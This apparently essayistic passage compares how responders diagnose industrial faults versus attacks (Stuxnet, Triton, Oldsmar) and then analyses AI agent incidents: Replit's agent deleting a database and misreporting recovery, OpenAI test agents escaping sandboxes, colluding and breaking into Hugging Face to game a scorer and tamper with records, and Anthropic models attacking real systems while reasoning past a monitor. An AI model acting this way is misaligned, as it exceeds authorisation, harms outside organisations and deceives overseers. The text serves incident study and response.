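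The attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz took longer to discover. A program now called Stuxnet ran the plant's centrifuges too fast for a few minutes and, weeks later, slowed them almost to a stop. An earlier version shut valves on the centrifuges while looping 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, so operators in the control room saw nothing wrong. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009.

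US officials later told reporters that the Iranians had blamed bad parts and poor workmanship and dismissed some staff. Those officials had an interest in making the operation sound clever, so they may have embellished the account, but it's plausible because this model of centrifuge broke down often anyway. The version that changed the speeds was in circulation by June 2009. A security company in Belarus found it a year later while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting, and outside researchers needed several more months to work out what it was built to damage. As far as is publicly known, nobody at Natanz identified the attack from the behaviour of the centrifuges.

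In June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Safety controllers are separate from the computers that run a plant, and they stop it when conditions become dangerous. E&E News reports that specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, came to assess an apparently malfunctioning unit. They found nothing wrong with it, according to the podcast Darknet Diaries, and the plant soon restarted. According to an MIT Technology Review article reposted by InfoSec News, the plant attributed the outage to a mechanical glitch.

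Two months later, on the evening of 4 August, six of the controllers tripped and the plant shut down again. The engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. This time the owners called in investigators, who found malware, now known as Triton, that could take control of the safety system remotely. A single controller might simply be faulty, but six that fail together while everything around them looks normal need a common cause. That cause could still have been a software bug rather than an attack.

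A flaw in the attackers' code had triggered the shutdowns. If they had written it better, the plant would probably have had no symptoms to misread. Attacks mistaken for faults stay in the records as broken parts unless someone discovers them, so nobody can use the famous cases to work out how often this happens.

### Alarms that may have had no attacker

In November 2011, a pump failed at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. The state's intelligence centre reported that hackers had broken into the control system from Russia and burned the pump out. Its main evidence was an entry in the utility's log showing a login from a Russian internet address. Joe Weiss, who co-wrote the Maroochy study, made the report public, and the incident became news around the world as perhaps the first foreign cyberattack to damage American infrastructure.

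The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. The utility had asked him to look at some data in June, while he was on a family holiday in Russia, and he connected from there. His username was in the log beside the address, but nobody called him before the report went out. Less than two weeks after the original report, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security said they had found no evidence of an intrusion. The login also came five months before the failure, which should have weakened the case considerably, though a responder who already suspected hackers could assume they had been waiting.

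The incident at Oldsmar, Florida, is harder to classify. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the town's water plant reported that the cursor on his screen had moved by itself and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He immediately changed the setting back. He had seen the cursor move earlier that day but was not concerned, because his supervisors often used the computer remotely. Three days later, the county sheriff announced that someone had tried to poison the water.

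Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Oldsmar* treats the event as a cyberattack. It also notes that the plant had alarms for dangerous chemical levels, and that officials estimated the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. But in 2023 Al Braithwaite, who was city manager when it happened, called it a "non-event" and said the operator had probably made the change himself by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the incident.

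The failure to confirm an intrusion doesn't rule one out, and Braithwaite had reasons to prefer an account in which nobody had broken into his city's plant. But it does mean that for two years people cited Oldsmar as a proven attack when the evidence supported only a possible one. If Braithwaite is right, the city overlooked the simplest kind of instructed behaviour, the operator's own input.

When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, people suspected a cyberattack within hours, and the president of Andalusia called it the most likely cause. The next day Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said it had found no sign of an intrusion into its control systems, but a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage and the government refused to rule out any explanation. About seven weeks after the blackout, the government's investigators reported that they had found no evidence of a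 cyberattack. They concluded that the voltage had risen too high, that the grid had lacked the means to bring it down, and that power stations had disconnected one after another.

Only some of what happened in those seven weeks was over-attribution. Investigating sabotage after a blackout that size is sensible and doesn't require believing it happened. The Andalusian president went further by naming a most likely cause before anyone had examined the grid's records. Red Eléctrica's early denial also deserved some caution, since an operator can miss an intruder on the first day, but it was at least based on a check of the systems.

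### What separates a fault from an attack

The simplest clue to an attack is that the trouble returns after engineers have replaced the part they blame. At Maroochy it continued after a complete reinstallation, and at Petro Rabigh it came back two months after the manufacturer had found nothing wrong. But recurrence shows only that the repair missed the cause, which can also happen with an ordinary fault, as it did with the Lion Air sensor.

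Another clue is a display that disagrees with an independent instrument. The runway lights exposed the false glideslope, and someone standing beside a centrifuge at Natanz might have heard what the screens didn't show. A broken sensor can cause the same disagreement, as it did on Qantas 72, so the pattern of disagreement is more informative. A failed sensor usually affects only the readings that depend on it. If several displays that don't share a sensor all show a healthy process while the process is plainly in trouble, somebody may be feeding them false data. The same thing could happen if their data all passes through one computer that has frozen, so the operator should check for that too.

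Timing can link a failure to a person. The laptop in Boden's car had recorded when it started up and shut down, and from 28 February those times matched the attacks that Yager had logged. A single match would mean little on a system that people log into every day, but dozens are hard to explain by chance. In the Illinois case, the login and the failure were five months apart, so timing did not link them. A login identifies an account, so the next step is to telephone its owner. In Illinois, that call would have settled the matter in minutes.

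Attacks also tend to be selective. Boden disabled alarms, Triton was built for safety controllers, and Stuxnet did nothing unless it found the arrangement of equipment used at Natanz. Corrosion, by contrast, damages equipment regardless of its function. However, faults can look selective if the affected machines share a supplier, a software version or a power supply, so investigators should rule these out before they infer a purpose. It helps to ask who else has the same problem. In the French and Israeli trial, a crew that asked the controller about GPS trouble would have heard that another aircraft had reported it some ten minutes earlier. That would suggest a false signal in the area, because a failed receiver in one aircraft doesn't affect another.

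Yager's renumbering was probably more useful than any of these, because it tested for an intruder without waiting for evidence to accumulate. The change could not affect a genuine fault in station 14 but would expose anyone impersonating it. The intruder's move to a new number after Yager blocked the old one was even stronger evidence, since a corroded part can't change its number in response to being blocked. The operator could do something similar by giving her pump's controller a new address and watching for start commands sent to the old one. She would need to tell her colleagues first, or one of them might send such a command in good faith.

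A person or an AI agent could react this way, and Hugging Face's outside attacker turned out to be a set of OpenAI's models.

### How an attacker can imitate a fault

Any of these clues can fail if the attacker knows what responders look for. Boden sent his messages using the numbers of real pumping stations, so for weeks the traffic appeared to come from the council's own equipment. Witnesses at his trial said he knew more about the system than even the council's technical staff were likely to know.

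Attackers can also disguise an attack as a fault by making it slow or weak enough that its effects resemble ordinary trouble. In the French and Israeli trial, the GPS position drifted slowly enough that crews wouldn't notice until an alert sounded. A false glideslope that ends one kilometre too far along the runway puts an aircraft about 170 feet too high, which a pilot could mistake for an imprecise approach. Stuxnet wore out machines that were already known to break often, and it left weeks between its attacks.

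A more ambitious attacker could exploit the responders' habits. Gontar and colleagues point out that if pilots follow their procedures automatically, someone who knows those procedures can control what they do next by choosing which alarm to set off. Most of the pilots in the A320 experiment abandoned a safe landing when they heard "Pull Up", as their training requires. Similarly, a thief who wanted engineers to connect a laptop to a protected controller could cause a small fault in the controller that needs a laptop to repair.

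Imitation has limits, because an attacker has to keep every independent source consistent. Changing a pressure reading on a screen is much easier than also changing the dial on the pipe, the sound of the pump and the electricity it draws. So responders learn most by checking something that the suspect computer doesn't control. They shouldn't treat a lack of clues as a sign of a clever attacker, since a corroded sensor would leave none either.

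### Why a wrong diagnosis costs more in a plant

A pilot under attack can often treat the problem as a fault and land safely, mainly because most cockpit procedures, including the emergency steps pilots memorize, don't depend on the cause. When the GPS alert sounded in the French and Israeli trial, the crews broke off the approach, as they would have with a broken receiver. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues argue that pilots should handle faults and attacks in much the same way, but they want pilots to train for attacks because diagnosis took so long.

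Aircraft also have alternatives that one attacker can't easily interfere with all at once. The pilots who gave up on the false glideslope landed by satellite navigation, by radar guidance from the ground or by sight. An attacker's transmitter also covers a limited area, and the crew will be out of it or on the ground within hours.

An intruder with access to a plant's computers still has it after engineers replace a pump. Because plants run for years, the intruder also has time to learn how the plant works. The attackers at Petro Rabigh had two more months after the first shutdown. By then they had compromised the safety system meant to prevent an explosion if everything else failed. Julian Gutmanis, a consultant who helped with the response, found the work nerve-racking because the plant had already restarted, according to WaterISAC, a security group for water utilities. "We knew that we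 couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems," he said.

This difference has exceptions. Treating an attack as a fault serves pilots badly when no procedure fits, as with the rising fuel gauges, or when the usual response is to switch off a system they may need later. A plant operator who takes manual control of a pump loses nothing by leaving the cause open for an hour. The cause matters when the attacker can come back after the repair. For an airline, this becomes a concern once the aircraft has landed, because mechanics who replace a healthy GPS receiver will send the next crew into the same false signals.

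Eymoz and colleagues surveyed their pilots after telling them about the attacks, and more than 90% of the twelve who replied said they were now more aware of the need to report possible cyber events. The researchers also warn that, because such attacks are so rare, training could lead crews to blame them for any problem that has no procedure. A pilot can avoid both overlooking an attack and wrongly blaming one by reporting what she saw, when and where, and which instruments disagreed. Writing "GPS receiver failed" or "GPS attack" instead leads the next person who reads the logbook to treat the cause as settled.

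## How responders first read AI agent incidents

Unlike a pump or an aircraft, an AI agent can give responders a written explanation of why it did something. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it to change nothing without his permission. When he asked what had happened, it wrote that it had "panicked", and news stories repeated the word as if it explained the deletion.

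The agent's statement that it panicked may explain very little about why it deleted the database. Language models learn from human writing, and an engineer who had just wiped a database might well say that she had panicked, so a model could produce the same apology whatever had led to the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, which was easier to check and turned out to be wrong when he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep live databases separate from the ones its agents experiment on, a fix that works whether or not anything in the agent resembled panic.

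When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face a year later, responders made a series of judgements from alerts, logs and an outage, without any such confession. Most of those judgements were partly right.

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through one particular weakness. The model proves it got in by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, and had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

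The agents were supposed to work alone, but in May, during training, some began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, starting with a request for a missing file. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed this activity late that month, along with some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool reported that something was scanning the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

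The staff had identified the source correctly, but knowing which process set off an alarm doesn't settle whether that process is doing what it should. They seem to have read the scan as instructed behaviour because it came from a hacking test. However, the agents had been told to attack a particular target, which was neither Artifactory nor the rest of the network. The message board was a stronger clue that something was wrong, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and they had no approved reason to write to each other.

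OpenAI doesn't say why the staff gave this advice. In their defence, a hacking test probably sets off security alarms quite often, and a team that stopped the test every time would never finish it. The staff also seem to have missed the most serious part of the incident. The day before, agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory and created accounts for themselves there, which responders didn't discover for another eight days. Still, pausing the test to look further would have done little harm.

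### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and it stopped working. The responders who began to restore it on 5 July looked at what had been using the server and found an administrator account that nobody had authorised, along with other changes. They concluded that someone or something had taken control of the service, although the overload alone could have passed for an ordinary fault.

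Their first steps were good whatever the cause. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over the next day they rebuilt the service and blocked the route to administrator access, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

The restart shows that the responders had treated the event as a security hole. Closing the hole wasn't enough if the cause was unsanctioned pursuit, because the agents would still have the same task. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

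The rebuild had erased the old board, so the agents couldn't have been continuing from its notes. OpenAI points out that the main model involved had trained during the weeks when that board existed, and the habit may have survived in the model. As at Maroochy, the trouble came back after a rebuild, a sign that the repair had missed the cause, but this time it came back in less than a day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance. Yet a team had seen it in May, and the responders of 27 June had recognised what it was. So the company had the most telling clue before it restarted the tests, but the people handling the incident didn't. Something similar happened at Lion Air, where the crew that found the right switch apparently didn't tell the next crew about it.

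OpenAI has since conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. For the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. Tracing the alert to a test would not have been enough, because the alert was genuine. But the rule would have applied only if someone had classed a network scan during a hacking test as severe.

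OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight about this incident, so it may do less well on the next one.

### Hugging Face's unknown attacker

AI agents were inside Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. The company detected the intrusion, shut them out on 13 July and told the public three days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions from many short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face thought the agent system was built on a tool for security research, but didn't know which model it used.

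Hugging Face boldly concluded within days that AI agents had done this by themselves, and it was right. But its suggestions about the model's origin went beyond its evidence. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into dropping its restrictions or a freely downloadable model that had none. In both cases, it assumed that a person had set out to attack the company. It didn't mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own model with the restrictions turned down. The security-research tool was weak evidence of such testing, since criminals use these tools too.

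Hugging Face also wrote of separating genuine damage from "decoy activity". A decoy is something an attacker plants to mislead. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said in a longer report at the end of July that most of the agent's 17,600 actions had failed. These may not be the actions it had earlier called decoys, but trial and error on that scale leaves a confusing trail, and a responder who already believes there is a clever attacker can easily mistake it for deliberate deception.

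The misreading did little harm. Hugging Face closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, advised users to replace theirs and brought in forensic specialists. These steps were right whoever was responsible. The company also reported the incident to law enforcement, which suits a human attack best but was sensible while the attacker was unknown.

Hugging Face's own intent was misjudged during the investigation. When it asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack log, their safety filters blocked many of the requests because they were full of attack commands. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The filters had only the text of each request, which makes it hard to distinguish a responder from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own computers.

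### How OpenAI found its own models

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and possible victim, to find out whether the breach had exposed any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July.

By then a reader who knew all the relevant facts could have suspected more, but nobody seems to have put them together. Hugging Face had described AI agents that had a security-research tool and worked from many sandboxes over one weekend. OpenAI had been running a large hacking test in sandboxes that weekend. OpenAI also knew that agents in an earlier run had taken over Artifactory, and some of its staff knew that agents had reached the internet in May.

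That is easier to see afterwards. Many organisations use Hugging Face, and OpenAI thought its sandboxes were closed, so the chance that its own test was responsible would have looked small. But a small chance can justify an easy check, and looking for unexpected traffic from the sandboxes to Hugging Face would probably have taken little effort compared with what was at stake.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to Artifactory, and responders again traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. A similar finding on 27 June had reassured the on-call staff. This time OpenAI began stopping the tests, although it says nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face.

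On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account, which meant that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

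This evidence was much better than anything available on 16 July. Plenty of attackers could use many sandboxes, but very few would hold the same stolen credentials, use the same storage account and leave behind the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI's account doesn't say when Hugging Face found that name or whether anyone recognised it. If Hugging Face had the name by 16 July, it might have learned several days sooner whose agents they were if it had called OpenAI, much as a call to Jim Mimlitz would have explained the Illinois pump failure.

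### What the agents were after

OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July, one day after making the connection, and immediately offered a motive. OpenAI (2026) wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". By its account, the models guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's longer report, later gave a gentler account, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. Forlini presented the report under a heading that said the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

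Carreira's observation doesn't support that heading, because a burglar who takes care not to break anything still knows he is in someone else's house. A human intruder might also use the setting to learn what a stolen account can do without causing a noticeable disruption, so it isn't clear evidence of good intentions.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, published a third account on 26 August, after OpenAI let their staff examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

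METR found that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work. Their reasoning seems to have gone like this:

1. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible, because nobody could reach the flag through the weakness they had to use. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.
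2. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the correct answer without breaking into anything.
3. They had read the research paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and fail them if they had cheated.
4. They therefore looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues to how it worked.

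The third step was a mistake. The agents attacked another company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make, when they could have handed in their flags and passed.

Whether the agents wanted the answers or the scorer changes what a responder should expect. If they wanted the answers, they should have lost interest once they had them, but they had the flags two days before the main attack and carried on.

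OpenAI's first account was more incomplete than wrong. METR used an AI model to classify the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computers that could be useful to share | 66 |
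| Looking around in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was interest in the scorer for about 60 of them and interest in solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't check these classifications closely and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records for the answer they contained or for what they revealed about the scoring. The exact split is therefore not very reliable, but the near-universal interest in the scorer is harder to dismiss.

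METR also found evidence that the agents knew they were hacking. In the samples it examined, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another went ahead anyway, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". According to OpenAI, some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Written reasoning may not reflect what drives an agent, but these remarks at least show that many of them had considered whether the attack was allowed. The samples contained only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't show how many of the 700 wrote such things.

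### One attack with several kinds of agent

Most of the harmful behaviour in this incident still looks like unsanctioned means to an assigned goal, because the agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. But the records also show some agents drifting towards goals nobody had assigned. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help other agents. One wrote that its task had been an exploit challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI thinks the agents learned to collaborate from training that rewarded models for working together.

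METR notes that other agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the task didn't authorise it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one proceeded. Its conduct resembles following an instruction, but the other agent had no authority to give one.

So there is no single answer to what the AI wanted here. Stopping the whole test was the right response whatever the mixture of motives, but preventing a repeat requires several different fixes. OpenAI says it is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and that it is isolating its sandboxes better. Training models to stop at impossible tasks would do little for an agent that had taken up someone else's task, and teaching them to distrust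 unauthorised instructions would do little for one that was working alone.

### How far the investigators could see

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and soon had about 285. After their first visit, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. The 285 transcripts turned out to cover only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them enough transcripts to bring the total to about 1,300. The agents in this larger set accounted for well over 95% of the messages.

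The investigators' understanding changed a good deal as the evidence grew. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent who was one of the most important organisers, but they first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They didn't learn until their third visit that some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer and not the investigators. The published account would have been much less detailed if the work had ended after two days, as OpenAI and METR originally planned.

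Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for the researchers to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but says it could have missed one. Any errors from relying on the model probably make the agents look better than they were.

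The terms of the investigation also limited it. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing choices. OpenAI had locked away the research model for safety, so the investigators couldn't question it or test it under different conditions.

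Two gaps in METR's investigation matter particularly for judging the responders. METR didn't examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of what staff knew and decided on 27 June and 5 July comes from OpenAI alone. It also didn't ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Many of them, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and nobody can say what they would have done with their access if they had continued. The investigators never learned why they stopped.

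### "Went rogue" and "accidental"

Journalists had to describe the incident long before most of this evidence was available. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) used the most cautious wording. "Caused by" leaves intent open, since even a corroded sensor can cause a flood. However, the headline mentions only one model, and OpenAI had said there were several.

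Other headlines more readily attributed a motive. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported the same announcement and added that the models had done it to cheat. OpenAI had also said this about cheating, but it hadn't said that the models were being secretive. METR later found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely about hiding from people. "Secretly" may have meant only that OpenAI hadn't noticed, though many readers would take it as a description of the models.

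The next day, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, whose announcement doesn't contain it. The word is accurate in the sense that the models did something nobody had approved. But most of them were trying to pass a test, so it's misleading if it suggests that they had turned against their makers or acquired some grand aim of their own.

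In August, Willison called the same event an "accidental attack". It was an accident for OpenAI's staff, none of whom meant it to happen, but not for the agents, which picked Hugging Face as a place to look and worked for days to get in. "Went rogue" describes the agents, so the two labels are compatible. A reader who sees only the word "accidental" could easily conclude that something had merely malfunctioned.

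Even a question can contain an assumption about intent. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders were demanding more detail, including an answer to "How did it rationalize its behavior?" To rationalise something is to make excuses for it, so the question implies that the model had doubts and argued itself out of them. METR's evidence suggests that some agents did something like this. But the public could not have known that in July, and an agent that never considered whose computers it was using would have had nothing to rationalise.

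A headline writer on 21 July could have said that OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face without permission, and that description has held up. The labels that proved wrong were mostly attempts to say what the agents knew or wanted. Developers also find this hard to judge. Anthropic, for example, later revised its first verdict on its own models' break-ins.

### Withholding a verdict

A developer can also report an alarming failure without settling on a motive. Suppose two agents at a company treat routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denies doing so. The company could say that the agents may only have been trying too hard to finish a task, but that it has no satisfying explanation.

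When an incident is unexplained, recording what the agents did and offering a possible cause that no one has to rely on would be better than announcing after a day what all the evidence suggests. This needn't delay the response, since the company could restore its monitoring first.

The company in this example would have some reason to prefer the innocent explanation, but the false denial wouldn't fit that explanation well, because an agent that is merely too eager to finish has no obvious need to deny what it did. Still, the denial wouldn't prove a cover-up. Replit's agent falsely told Lemkin that his data was beyond recovery, and it may have just produced a plausible answer without checking. Responders can't tell from the wording of a false statement whether the agent was hiding something or hadn't checked.

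## Testing whether an AI agent acted deliberately

When an AI agent gives a false account of what it did, investigators can restart it from a record saved before it acted, change one detail, and see what it does, which is impossible with a human suspect. The restarted copy has only the information in that record and from its training, so it has no information about the investigators' questioning of other copies. Investigators can also show a fresh copy the evidence without the surrounding context, or measure the activity inside the model while it answers.

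People who ask whether an agent acted deliberately usually want to know whether it recognised that its targets were real, whether it thought it had permission, and whether it would have stopped if it had understood the situation correctly. The answers to these questions can differ from one another, as they did for the Anthropic models that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026.

### Two verdicts on the same records

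Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, one more than the company had first reported. Each happened during a hacking exercise that had a fictional target but was accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic hadn't told the models which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets | How the run ended |
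|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI and used credentials that leaked from a security company | They were simulated | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after a timer shut down its own target | They belonged to a sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
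| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | They were real but part of the exercise | It lost access, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a stranger's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target | They were part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

On 30 July, a week after starting its review, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. On 9 September it blamed the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning, meaning that they read evidence selectively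 to justify what they were doing.

Anthropic changed its mind about what the models believed, without discovering that they had done anything different. It later admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote, because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That was a good reason to publish before settling what the models believed, but it didn't justify claiming to know.

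The July report already contained grounds for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for its connections, and partly because the date was in 2026. That date might well seem odd to a model trained on older text, but Mythos 5 never reconsidered whether the internet was real.

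The research model, the newest of the three, stopped without being told to, which had also reassured Anthropic. But that one decision was poor evidence that the model was generally restrained. When investigators restarted it from just before the decision and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later in the others. If each batch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within a hundred actions would be about 43%. If a copy that continues once tends to keep continuing, the chance would be much lower. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

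### What the agent wrote

Anthropic's investigators relied most on the reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote alongside its actions. After 72% of its actions, the model described the results as part of a simulation, and after another 27% it didn't address whether they were real. It clearly called the evidence real only three times, or about 1%. One of those times, it noticed PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". By its next action, it was fairly confident again that nothing was real.

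So the possibility had come up and the model had connected it with harm, but its written reasoning can't show how much either thought influenced its actions.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through one of its offline monitors, an AI system that reviews runs afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

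A responder could learn from this to read the commands first, but the commands alone would not have revealed the problem with the research model. They looked like a normal exercise, and the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. It seems best to form a view from the actions, write it down, and then check whether the reasoning justifies changing it.

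### What the agent says when someone asks

Investigators question an agent by cutting the record of its run at a chosen point, inserting a message from a person, and collecting many answers. Anthropic did this at points throughout the Mythos 5 run, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by the model's 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400, although the evidence throughout that period indicated that its actions could affect real systems.

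The agent's answers also changed sharply for no good reason. When a run gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, the share of answers that acknowledged real effects rose from almost nothing to about 40%. If summarizing the earlier part of a run can change the answers that much, the agent's stated confidence was probably a poor guide to the evidence it had seen.

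Anthropic then described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when talking to people. That may be right, but promising privacy also implies that there is something to confess. Investigators could check by making the same promise to a model that has done nothing wrong and seeing whether it confesses too.

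When the model conceded some chance of real harm, they also asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it cut its estimate from 5% to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence, calling the original figure a lazy hedge. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of belief. Revising an estimate towards whatever lets you carry on is a bad sign, although a person who reconsiders an estimate isn't necessarily lying.

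Opus 4.7 changed its answer in the opposite direction. It initially said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When investigators asked who exactly had granted this authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. This is hard to interpret because the question strongly suggests its own answer. Language models are often agreeable, and one that did have permission might also have conceded. Anthropic found that small changes in wording affected the answers to many of its questions.

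### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

A model could have called the real internet a simulation simply because it couldn't tell the difference. To test this, investigators showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies labelled 79% of the results as real, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled 1% as real at the time.

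This is good evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, but weaker evidence of bias, because the two figures measure different things. The fresh copies had to answer the question, while the original model mentioned it only when it chose to. Anthropic had also told the original model that there was no internet access, so it could reasonably take a realistic system for a good simulation. The fresh copies' answers alone don't show that it was biased.

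The research model allows a fairer comparison because it spent a long stretch of its run deliberately testing whether the internet was real. It described 31% of the evidence from that stretch as signs of a real system, while fresh copies described 66% that way, a smaller but still large gap. When investigators replayed the whole stretch, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

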